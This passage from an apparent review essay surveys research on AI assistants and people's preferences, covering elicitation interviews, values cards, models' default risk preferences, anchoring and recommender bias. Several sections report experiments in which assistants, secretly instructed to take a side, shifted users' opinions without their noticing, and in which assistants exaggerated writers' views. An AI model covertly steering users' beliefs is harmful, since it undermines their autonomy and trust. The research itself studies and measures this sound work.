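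Ellis and Huang's fourth agent saw both the choices and the instructions. In the April data, the two pointed to different lotteries in a quarter of cases, and Claude then followed the instructions 66% of the time, although they were the less accurate guide. As a result, it was right less often (72%) than the agent that saw only the choices (75% in that version). GPT-5.4 followed the instructions about half the time. If the aim is to predict, Claude gave the instructions too much weight. But Ellis and Huang allow that there is a case for an agent that puts what people tell it above what it infers. Someone who writes "keep me away from long shots" but has a record of picking them may be asking for help to stop, and would not welcome an agent that kept picking them, even if it predicted their choices accurately.

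Information about the individual has added even less outside laboratory experiments with lotteries. Chen and colleagues held back some of their participants' ratings of replies from many models and tried to predict those ratings. Adding information about the person improved the predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone likes improved them by 1.11. People differed in stable ways, such as how much they liked long answers, but about six conversations each provided too little data to estimate these differences well. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 of the same people two years later and had each of them talk with four models, one of them trained further on that person's earlier ratings. According to Chen and colleagues, training on the individual's ratings brought only marginal gains over training on everyone's together.

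These results concern which of several replies people like, where tastes overlap a good deal and a few conversations reveal little about any one person, so they do not show that people all want the same thing. But they suggest that when an assistant seems to understand somebody, much of this may come from its knowledge of people in general. The user will find this hard to notice, because a statement that is true of most people is usually true of them too.

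### Interviews in which the model asks

If people describe themselves badly when faced with a blank page, a model could ask them questions instead. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) was the first substantial test of this idea with language models. Its method, generative active task elicitation, used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but the design is still influential.

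The model receives a short description of what it has to find out, such as which articles a person would like to read, together with the conversation so far. It asks the question it expects to be most informative, the person answers freely, and the model receives the answer as part of the conversation before asking its next question. The researchers tried three kinds of question: borderline cases that the model invented for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions. The interview stopped after five minutes, and the person then judged a set of new cases on their own. A model that had read the conversation estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case.

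If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The study measured how far and how quickly the interview raised this score above what the model got with no information about the person. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Instead of being interviewed, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some of those working on articles labelled examples.

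Interviews did better than people's own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons of final scores, and in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, though on the bread question the difference could have been chance. People also found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. For email addresses, the model predicted slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. This may be noise, but one participant, like the lottery players, did not follow their own stated rule. They wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in .edu.

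Transcripts show that a question can draw out distinctions that a written paragraph may not. The model asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant had no problem with that, but said that stealing to get back at the corporation would be different. The model had not mentioned revenge, but its example prompted the participant to make the distinction.

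### Did the interview change people's minds?

An interview that prompts people to draw distinctions might also create preferences. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared, for each test case, the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were about the same, so the researchers concluded that talking to the model had not shifted people's judgments.

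This evidence is useful but limited. The comparison was between groups, so if the interview had made some people more tolerant of theft and others less, the shares could have stayed the same while many individuals changed their minds. The groups were also small. On the bread question, 91 people had been interviewed and 30 had written a paragraph. With groups of that size, chance typically produces a gap of about ten percentage points on a single case. The comparison would probably have detected a large shift in one direction across many cases, but it might have missed a modest one.

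The comparison group had also just put their views into words, so if articulating a preference changes it, both groups would have changed. Participants reported that the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of, which is a way of influencing people even if their later judgments are the same on average.

Above all, the model in this experiment only asked questions. It never told participants what they seemed to value or offered a statement for them to accept. The null result therefore supports having an assistant answer "What do I really want?" with questions, but it isn't evidence for or against answering with a conclusion.

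Later work has tried to train models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with complete descriptions of people's taste in films and removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. For each piece, a large model wrote a question that would have elicited it. They then trained a smaller model on these steps in reverse, so that it learned to ask about genres first and about directors and subgenres later. The training made the smaller model better at recovering the full description.

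However, a second model answered its questions in place of a person. This model had the full description and replied "I don't know" whenever the description had no answer. Such a user has all its preferences before the conversation starts and cannot acquire new ones. In Slovic's terms, this is archaeology, and the researchers supplied the preferences to be found. The method may well be good at finding existing preferences, but the test could not have shown whether it also creates new ones.

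### Cards that the model drafts and the person approves

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, let the model write the statement, which Li and colleagues had not done. They wanted to collect values from the public that could guide how AI systems behave. They call their process moral graph elicitation, and tried it with 500 people who were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation.

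Each participant picked one of three requests that a chatbot might receive. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion who asks what she should do, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third from someone asking about weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant then answered questions from GPT-4 about what an assistant should consider in replying. People often answered with a slogan or a rule, so GPT-4 could follow up with questions about what good thing the rule was there to protect, when they had lived by the value themselves and what they had focused on at the time, or what somebody they admired would focus on.

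The question about attention follows from the paper's definition of a value, which is narrower than the usual one. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the things people look for when they choose and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might look for a place that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. The restaurant being open is a practical requirement, while the wish for quiet reflects something they care about. A word like "honesty" is too vague on this definition, because one person who values honesty looks for precise wording that can't be misread, while another attends to whether the words feel true as they say them.

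Once GPT-4 had enough material, it drafted a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of the things the person attends to. The person could ask for changes until they were satisfied. GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a character moved from one value to another. Participants read these next and said whether the character had become wiser. Their judgments linked the cards into a network called the moral graph, with 85 values and 100 links. The process took a typical participant 15 minutes.

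Nearly everyone (97%) arrived at a card, including people who opened with "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and many said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them. People who began with ideological statements were as likely as the rest to say their values had been expressed.

### What approval proves

Participants' approval shows that they did not find the card plainly wrong, and because they could edit it, their approval is stronger evidence than approval of a fixed text would be. But it does not show that the card describes them better than another would have. Testing that would have required giving some participants a card written for somebody else, or one that departed from what they had said, and the study did not do this. Such a test would be useful because people in experiments on choice blindness have defended choices they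 never made.

Participants in the study saw a mixture of cards from all three requests and selected those that would be wise to apply to their own. They selected cards from their own request 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply beyond the situations they came from, which they may. But the cards may also be worded so agreeably that most people would accept most of them, even a card about weapons for a question about abortion. The person who began with "Abortion is murder" and ended with a card about life experience and good advice may have found the value behind the slogan, or may have accepted a milder statement than the one they believe because it was well put and unobjectionable.

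The model also influenced the later judgments. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change of value looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and people then judged whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues call this susceptibility to the model's biases an obvious drawback. They also did not check whether the cards predicted anything participants later did.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran what comes closest to that missing check. They had people choose between films, or between actions in moral dilemmas, and used a model to put into words what each choice seemed to reveal. To do this, the model first wrote reasons for choosing each of many options and boiled them down to ten named qualities, such as emotional depth or action in the case of films. Each option then got a score on every quality. The sum of these scores, each multiplied by the weight a person gives that quality, is the option's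 utility *u*, and the probability that the person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)).

Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the choice becomes more predictable as the difference in utility grows. The system has to learn the weights.

Some participants made 20 choices and gave no other feedback. Others also saw three of the system's conclusions after each choice, for example that they like highly emotional films. One group could affirm or remove each conclusion, and another could move it along a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system then adjusted its weights to fit. This table compares the results with those of a system that learned from choices alone. In the lower rows, a positive number means that people preferred the summary of their tastes that drew on their feedback.

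| | Moral dilemmas (450 people) | Films (449 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Accuracy, choose a level | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |
| Preference for the summary, affirm or remove | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Preference for the summary, choose a level | +0.64 | +1.37 |

In three of the four cases, people's corrections to the drafted conclusions made the predictions more accurate. The corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices, as is usual for an assistant with a new user.

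The exception is the group that affirmed or removed conclusions about films. Their feedback did not improve the predictions (the small fall in accuracy could easily be chance), yet they clearly preferred the summary built on it and rated its predictions more highly. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned the system's settings afterwards to measure accuracy, while participants had judged summaries produced live with cruder settings. Still, participants had approved many of the summary's statements one by one a few minutes earlier, which may be why it seemed right to them.

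On films, feedback improved accuracy only when people moved a conclusion along a scale, which required them to ask how much they liked emotional films. Affirming a conclusion took less effort and did not improve accuracy. This difference may matter for assistants, because a chatbot that says "It sounds as if security matters most to you. Is that right?" is only asking the person to affirm its conclusion.

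### What fills the gaps

No one's description of themselves will cover every choice an agent has to make for them. Researchers have begun to measure what agents pick in the cases the description leaves out.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models pairs of options for "your annual financial portfolio" and asked which they preferred, without saying how much risk the investor could bear. Each investment had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the return may vary, both in percent. Buchanan and Foster modelled the choices with the same kind of formula as above, taking the value of an investment to be

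V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

The number β measures risk aversion. An agent with a β of zero considers only the expected return, and the higher β is, the more return it will give up to reduce risk. All twelve models came out risk averse, but to very different degrees, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3.

If one investment has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 10% and 30%, Qwen values the first at 5 − 0.0031 × 125, or about 4.6, and the second at 10 − 0.0031 × 1,000, or 6.9, so it leans towards the riskier one. For Ministral the values are about 3.6 and −1.4, so it leans towards the safer one. Two models from the same company can also differ. GPT-4o, with β at about 0.007, would lean towards the safer investment, and GPT-4o mini, at about 0.004, towards the riskier. A person who asked either of them where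 to put their savings, without mentioning risk, would have no way of knowing that the answer depended on which model they asked.

The models nearly always ranked three investments without contradiction, and never favoured one that was worse on both counts. But they also responded to things that should make no difference. When both options were the same investment, nine of the twelve models strongly favoured one label over the other. This is harmless in itself, since the money ends up in the same place. Adding a third, plainly inferior option had a more serious effect. It shifted how strongly the models preferred one of the original two, which can change the decision when the two are close. A person who lets a model choose for them replaces their own sensitivity to irrelevant details, such as those behind the preference reversals, with the model's.

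The models in the study had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and more capable models were already available when the researchers tested them in June 2026. A model that reasons at length, or asks how soon the person will need the money, might behave differently.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, 2026) examined choices with no right answer, between numbers, baby names and fictional cities. Models had strong preferences that recurred consistently, but seemingly unimportant changes to the question could alter them radically. The results also shifted in unexpected ways when models both drew up the list of alternatives and ranked it, as happens when a parent asks an assistant to suggest some names and then say which is best. The parent may take the recommendation for a judgment about their family, when it could equally be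 the name this model tends to prefer when asked in that way.

If many people leave the same preference unstated and rely on the same model, its default preferences could also concentrate their purchases and investments on the same few options. Developers can change those defaults. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 (8B), towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045. Its choices on investments it had not seen before implied levels of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They present this as a way for people to give an agent their own attitude to risk when they delegate a decision to it. Those people would first have to know their attitude and be able to retrain the model. Most users can only tell an assistant how much risk they are willing to take, and they may not realise they need to.

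## Writing assistants that suggest an opinion

When an assistant fills in part of an opinion someone is writing, the person often keeps its wording, and this may change what they think. The clearest tests use autocomplete, in which a tool offers to finish the sentence someone is typing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Biased suggestions moved participants' own opinions towards the bias, and most participants did not notice.

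### The first experiment, on social media

The design comes from an earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 Americans replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. When the others stopped typing for about a second and a half, grey text appeared letter by letter, continuing their sentence. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

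GPT-3 generated the suggestions, with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society or, for another group, why it is bad. At first, its suggestions still agreed with any writer who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. After that, 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side.

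Independent judges then labelled each sentence people had written. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 35% of the unaided writers said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts in opinion were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The essays had shifted more than twice as far, by about half a standard deviation.

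Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask people what they had believed before it, since stating a view beforehand can commit a person to it. These answers also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions. It seems that some people remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it had been.

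### Five more topics and a fixed list

Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the design to other topics and added comparisons the first study lacked. Dolan (2026) describes their method in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third read the model's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without autocomplete. The survey afterwards included questions on unrelated topics to hide what the study was about.

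Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". Those who wrote with the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one step, say from "not sure" to a mild yes, or that fewer people moved further. The fixed list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete.

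In the second experiment, the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task, to see how far each person's opinion moved. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant began answering "Should the death penalty be illegal?" with "In my view", the tool suggested that it should be, because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions again moved towards the suggestions, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not change.

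Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media as their topic partly because few people hold entrenched views on it. The new topics include older disputes such as the death penalty, which Americans have argued about for decades, and suggestions still had an effect on these. However, four of the new study's six authors had also worked on the 2023 experiment, so a repeat by a separate group would make the finding more secure.

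About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 30% of people whose view the assistant opposed noticed its slant. The figure was 10% among those who agreed with the assistant, who had little reason to ask whether its suggestions were one-sided.

### Why opinions moved

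Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect than the suggestions did, which suggests that the suggestions did more than give people arguments they had not considered. However, people with the list saw the arguments once, before they began, while the suggestions kept arriving and were fitted to the sentence each person was writing, so some of the difference may come from repetition and timing. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that the essays favored the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas they would have expected arguments to persuade people gradually. This is weaker evidence, because it concerns what people typed, and a good argument could have persuaded them before they finished that first sentence.

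Another explanation is that people accepted suggestions to save effort, especially as they were being paid for the task. If so, the essays should be slanted, most of all those by people in a hurry, but survey answers should not change, because every answer takes the same effort to give. The essays partly fit this explanation. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38 and those who took four to six minutes by 0.20. The survey does not fit, because opinions changed there too. The tool did not save much time either. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalysed 1,291 of the 2023 writing sessions and found that people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, apparently because they spent so long reading its suggestions.

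A third explanation is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972. According to this theory, people without a firm attitude work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. Someone who reads back her own paragraph in favour of testing may conclude that she favours it. If the theory is right, people who put more of the assistant's view into their essays should shift more, people with weak opinions should shift most, and people who keep its view out of their writing should not shift at all. In the 2023 data, people who often accepted suggestions shifted strongly, but this is weak evidence for the theory because people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions.

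The last prediction seems to fail. In the testing experiment, roughly 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. But someone can reject a suggestion and still write about the idea in it. Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people right after they wrote with a biased assistant, playing back a recording of the session so they could say what they had been thinking. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said of the moment a suggestion appeared, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Two who disagreed with their assistant felt pushed to argue back, so they wrote about its subject anyway.

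Similarly, in the reanalysed sessions, when people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 65% higher. Some of this must be because people's writing shaped the suggestions, since the model continued whatever they had already begun. But people were randomly assigned an assistant, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about connections around the world. A person could therefore accept no suggestions and still spend five minutes writing about points the assistant had raised.

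Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a single mechanism. Besides self-perception, she mentions cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust the attitude they report to match what they have written, and biased scanning, in which the suggested points are easier to recall afterwards. Dissonance should shift attitudes most in people who wrote against a firm opinion, and self-perception in people who had no firm opinion. Biased scanning requires only attention to the suggestions, not writing, so it would explain why attitudes also shifted in people who accepted none of them.

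Writing alongside suggestions therefore seems to have some effect beyond that of new arguments or saved effort, but the evidence doesn't show whether the cause is biased scanning or self-perception. If it is biased scanning, the person with the job offer might undo the effect of a draft that was all about going by reading through the reasons for staying. If it is self-perception, sending the draft under their own name could be enough to persuade them that they want to go, even if it gave no new reason.

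### Why warnings failed here and worked elsewhere

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before the writing task that the suggestions were biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither changed how far their opinions moved. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warning to work, because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

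If self-perception is at work, the failure of the explanation afterwards is the more surprising of the two. Someone who learns that a tool has slanted her paragraph has less reason to treat it as evidence of what she thinks, but only if she believes the tool influenced her. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed was sure it had not, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". People who remember making each choice themselves may see nothing to correct, even though the assistant supplied the options.

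Warnings can make chatbots less persuasive in conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. People who had not seen the notice moved 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the notice cut that movement by 48% (with a margin of error from 37% to 60%). Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. But this would affect both groups alike, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. Adding to the notice which side the chatbot would take made no clear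 difference.

The two results may differ because the warnings were worded differently. Orchinik and Rand told people that a model can have motives beyond giving accurate information, while Science News compares the autocomplete warning to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The autocomplete experiment was also smaller and spread its participants over four topics, so it could more easily have missed a partial benefit. The setting may matter most. In a conversation, the chatbot makes the arguments, and a person who has been warned can discount them. With autocomplete, the person writes the argument themselves, so it looks like their own. No experiment has compared the two settings directly. If this explanation is right, a warning would do more for the person with the job offer when a chatbot tells them "You want to go" than when it drafts a message saying so for them to sign.

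### Showing people what the assistant values

Another idea is to show people the assistant's values before they start writing. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and turned its answers into bar charts. One chart showed how the model rated the importance of family, work, religion and other parts of life. The researchers then had 149 people from India and the United States each write two short texts with autocomplete, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request to their boss for two weeks' leave.

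Some participants saw no chart, and some saw a chart of the assistant's values before they wrote. Others first answered the same questions about themselves, then saw either the assistant's chart alone or one comparing its answers with their own. Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of the finished text that came from the assistant. It was 36% among people who saw no chart and 24% among those who saw the assistant's chart without first answering the questions. Across the three groups that saw a chart, reliance was on average about a fifth lower than in the group that saw none, but the difference was clearly more than chance only in the 24% group. Even there, the calculation appears to treat each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

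The researchers expected the side-by-side comparison to work best, but it did not. They suggest that comparing themselves with the assistant may have led people to see it as more like a person and to trust it more. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the charted values, so people did not cut back because they recognised those values in the suggestions. The chart may have worked simply as a reminder that the text came from a source with a standpoint.

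Gao and colleagues did not measure people's opinions afterwards. This is a serious gap because in the testing experiment, even people who accepted none of the assistant's words changed their opinions. A chart could get people to write more in their own words without reducing the assistant's influence on their opinions.

### Asking for help to say what one thinks

All these autocomplete experiments differ from asking an assistant to put one's own view into words. In the experiments that measured opinions, researchers deliberately biased the assistant, and the topics were public issues. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shifts may fade. In all the experiments, the suggestions appeared unasked, whereas the person with the job offer asks for them.

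The biggest difference is that the study's bias was deliberate. Without the second hidden instruction, Jakesch and colleagues' model tended to follow the writer. An assistant that nobody has steered will probably do the same, and so push different people in different directions. Someone who begins a message with "I'm excited about the job" is likely to get a continuation about excitement, and someone who begins with "I'm worried about us" is likely to get one about worry. The danger for an undecided person is that the assistant will develop whichever feeling they typed first.

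It is less clear whether people are easier to sway about their own lives than about public issues. They know more about their own lives, and one writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues rejected a suggestion because it described something the writer had not experienced. But self-perception should have the most effect when an attitude is weak, and the person with the job offer does not yet have a settled preference.

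Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied something closer to delegated articulation, because they used ordinary assistants that nobody had told to take a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political statements, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph on each. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. People changed only 23% of these paragraphs, and most of the changes were small. They preferred the assistant's version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

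More than 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On a 100-point scale, the assistants' versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Writers whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. Part of this gap is a statistical effect, because if readers happen to underrate a writer's own paragraph, they will tend to rate the assistant's version higher. But the assistants changed how writers came across even when they were given the full paragraph and only had to rewrite it.

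The person with the job offer would probably sound unsure in their own words, so an assistant's version could lead their partner to think the decision was nearly made. It might lead the person to think so too, since they also read the message, but Röttger and colleagues did not check whether writers became more confident.

Most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, the researchers warned some of them that it tends to do this, but the warning did not change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Instructing the model to keep to the writer's position did not reliably reduce the exaggeration. Having the model write several versions and automatically picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut it by about half, but people then preferred the assistant's text only 49% of the time,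 compared with 59% without this step. The more moderate versions also sounded less clear and confident, qualities people had liked.

Assistants do not always make opinions stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had none. These essays began with an open question, whereas the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had given the model a position. Perhaps an assistant sharpens a position it is given but otherwise avoids taking one. If so, the person with the job offer might get a firm or noncommittal statement, depending on how much they had already said.

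The slant of a suggestion does not always carry over into the text. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in students' writing, describes the evidence as mixed. It cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people's stories followed gender stereotypes even when the model suggested single words that went against them. A single word gives a writer much less to adopt than a 24-word argument or a complete message.

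Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that at least the initial idea is his. But he may still end up adopting the assistant's wording. Röttger and colleagues' writers also wrote down their own thoughts first, and most of the time they still preferred the assistant's version.

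## Being told what one likes or chose

If people reliably rejected false statements about what they want, their agreement with an assistant's statement would be good evidence that it is true. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by giving them false information about their own preferences. In some experiments, they show people a number, such as a rating a computer supposedly predicted for them, and measure how far their answers move towards it. In others, they present people with a choice they did not make as if it were their own, and ask them to explain it.

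### Prices from a Social Security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that anchoring affects what people will pay for ordinary goods. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number ($25 for a number ending in 25). They then named the most they would pay. A random draw decided which of the two answers counted, and students could end up buying something.

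Students with higher numbers named higher prices for every product. These are the average prices from the fifth of the class with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest:

| | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each average comes from only about 11 students, so the amounts are rough. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) repeated the procedure with ordinary goods and found much weaker effects.

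More than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a vague range of acceptable prices, and that their first answer then constrains the later ones. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. Once she has agreed to pay $25 for it, she has to value the better wine at more than $25, so her answers look orderly even though the first was nearly arbitrary. This complicates one of Ghafouri and colleagues' tests of a genuine preference, whether it fits with the person's related attitudes, since the later answers may fit because the person built them on the first.

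To check whether the students had been swayed only because they didn't know what keyboards cost, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people at MIT listen to an unpleasant 30-second tone. They asked some whether they would hypothetically hear it again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for listening to tones of various lengths. On average, people who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40, and those who had seen no figure asked for 44. They all knew how unpleasant the tone was, and the effect persisted as they heard it again.

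### Ratings that follow the prediction

Unlike a Social Security number, a recommender system's prediction, such as "You would give this 4.5 stars," is a claim about what a person likes. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three experiments on what happens when that claim is wrong.

In the first, people watched a sitcom episode and saw a rating that the system had supposedly predicted for them. The researchers had set it at either 4.5 or 1.5 stars. Viewers who saw the high prediction before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw the low one and 3.22 for those who saw none. The effect was about as large when the prediction appeared after the episode, so it can't have worked only by changing how people watched. But when the researchers described the system as still in testing, the gap shrank to a quarter of a star,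 which could easily be due to chance in groups of about 30.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes after seeing a real system's predictions, many of which the researchers had moved up or down by as much as 1.5 stars. For each star they added or removed, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect varied a great deal from person to person, and some people's ratings did not follow the predictions at all.

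People may have used the prediction only to work out what "four stars" means, without it changing how much they liked the joke. A later experiment with songs makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who had listened to a sample of a song offered almost 20% more for it when the displayed prediction was one star higher. They made their offers in cents rather than stars, so they weren't just copying the predicted number, but they may still have been unsure what a song is worth.

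A simple formula describes the pull of a prediction:

reported = (1 − w) × private + w × prediction

Here "private" is the rating the person would have given without seeing a prediction, and w is the weight given to the prediction. If the private rating stays the same and the prediction rises by one star, the reported rating rises by w stars, so the joke experiment puts w at about 0.35. If a viewer would privately give a film 3 stars but the system predicts 5, the viewer reports 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 5 = 3.7 stars.

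The system was wrong by 2 stars, but it measures an error of only 1.3. If it learns from the 3.7 rating, it will overrate similar films for this viewer, and showing those predictions will push up the viewer's next ratings too, so they will seem to confirm part of the system's mistake. If w were 1, viewers would repeat the prediction and the system would appear to make no errors. At 0.35, the ratings still correct the system, but not enough.

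*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* simulated this loop over time. The system's predictions became less accurate, and its users got less relevant and less varied items. Past ratings alone were unlikely to be enough to undo the bias, since a rating of 3.7 could come from someone who would have given 3.7 anyway or from someone who would otherwise have given 3.

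Something similar could happen with an assistant that saves notes. Suppose it tells the person with the job offer that security seems to matter most to them, and they reply, "Yes, I suppose so." If the assistant saves "values security most" as a fact and later recommends the safer option, it does so with no record of the person's doubt. A star rating would have preserved at least part of the disagreement.

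The form of a recommendation also affects how much it distorts people's ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a test of seven ways to display predicted ratings. Graphical displays distorted people's own ratings less than numbers did, but none eliminated the distortion. In another experiment, a list of recommended items without predicted ratings had no detectable effect on how people rated them. By analogy, an assistant that suggests three films may distort a person's later opinion of them less than one that says how much the person will enjoy each.

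### Answers from a language model

Experiments on how a language model's answers affect people's confidence have used questions with right answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answer, and could then reconsider. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but their average confidence rose from 67% to 78%. When they also saw how confident the model was, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and confidence from 69% to 85%. In both cases, confidence grew about twice as much as accuracy. If people's confidence about what they want rose in the same way, they could not easily tell that it had risen too far, because there is no answer key to check against.

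The model's answer may itself depend on a number in the conversation. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes experiments in which irrelevant numbers shifted models' estimates. How often this happens is uncertain. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tried 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and other details, and showed that researchers could reach different conclusions about this effect depending on which combination they picked. Suppose the person with the job offer mentions that a colleague moved for an extra $30,000 and asks what raise would make their own move worthwhile. The colleague's raise might lead the assistant to name a figure near $30,000, which the person might then use as a starting point.

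### Explaining a choice one did not make

Anchoring moves an answer by degrees. Other experiments replace the answer altogether and ask people to give reasons for it.

They build on a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In their best-known example, people compared four pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. The pairs were identical, but people explained their choices by describing differences between them, and nobody mentioned position. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list "Why did you take this job?" among the questions the article bears on, and summarise its answer as "we have no idea!" That goes too far, because little except position could influence a choice between identical stockings, while two jobs differ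 in ways that people can notice and care about.

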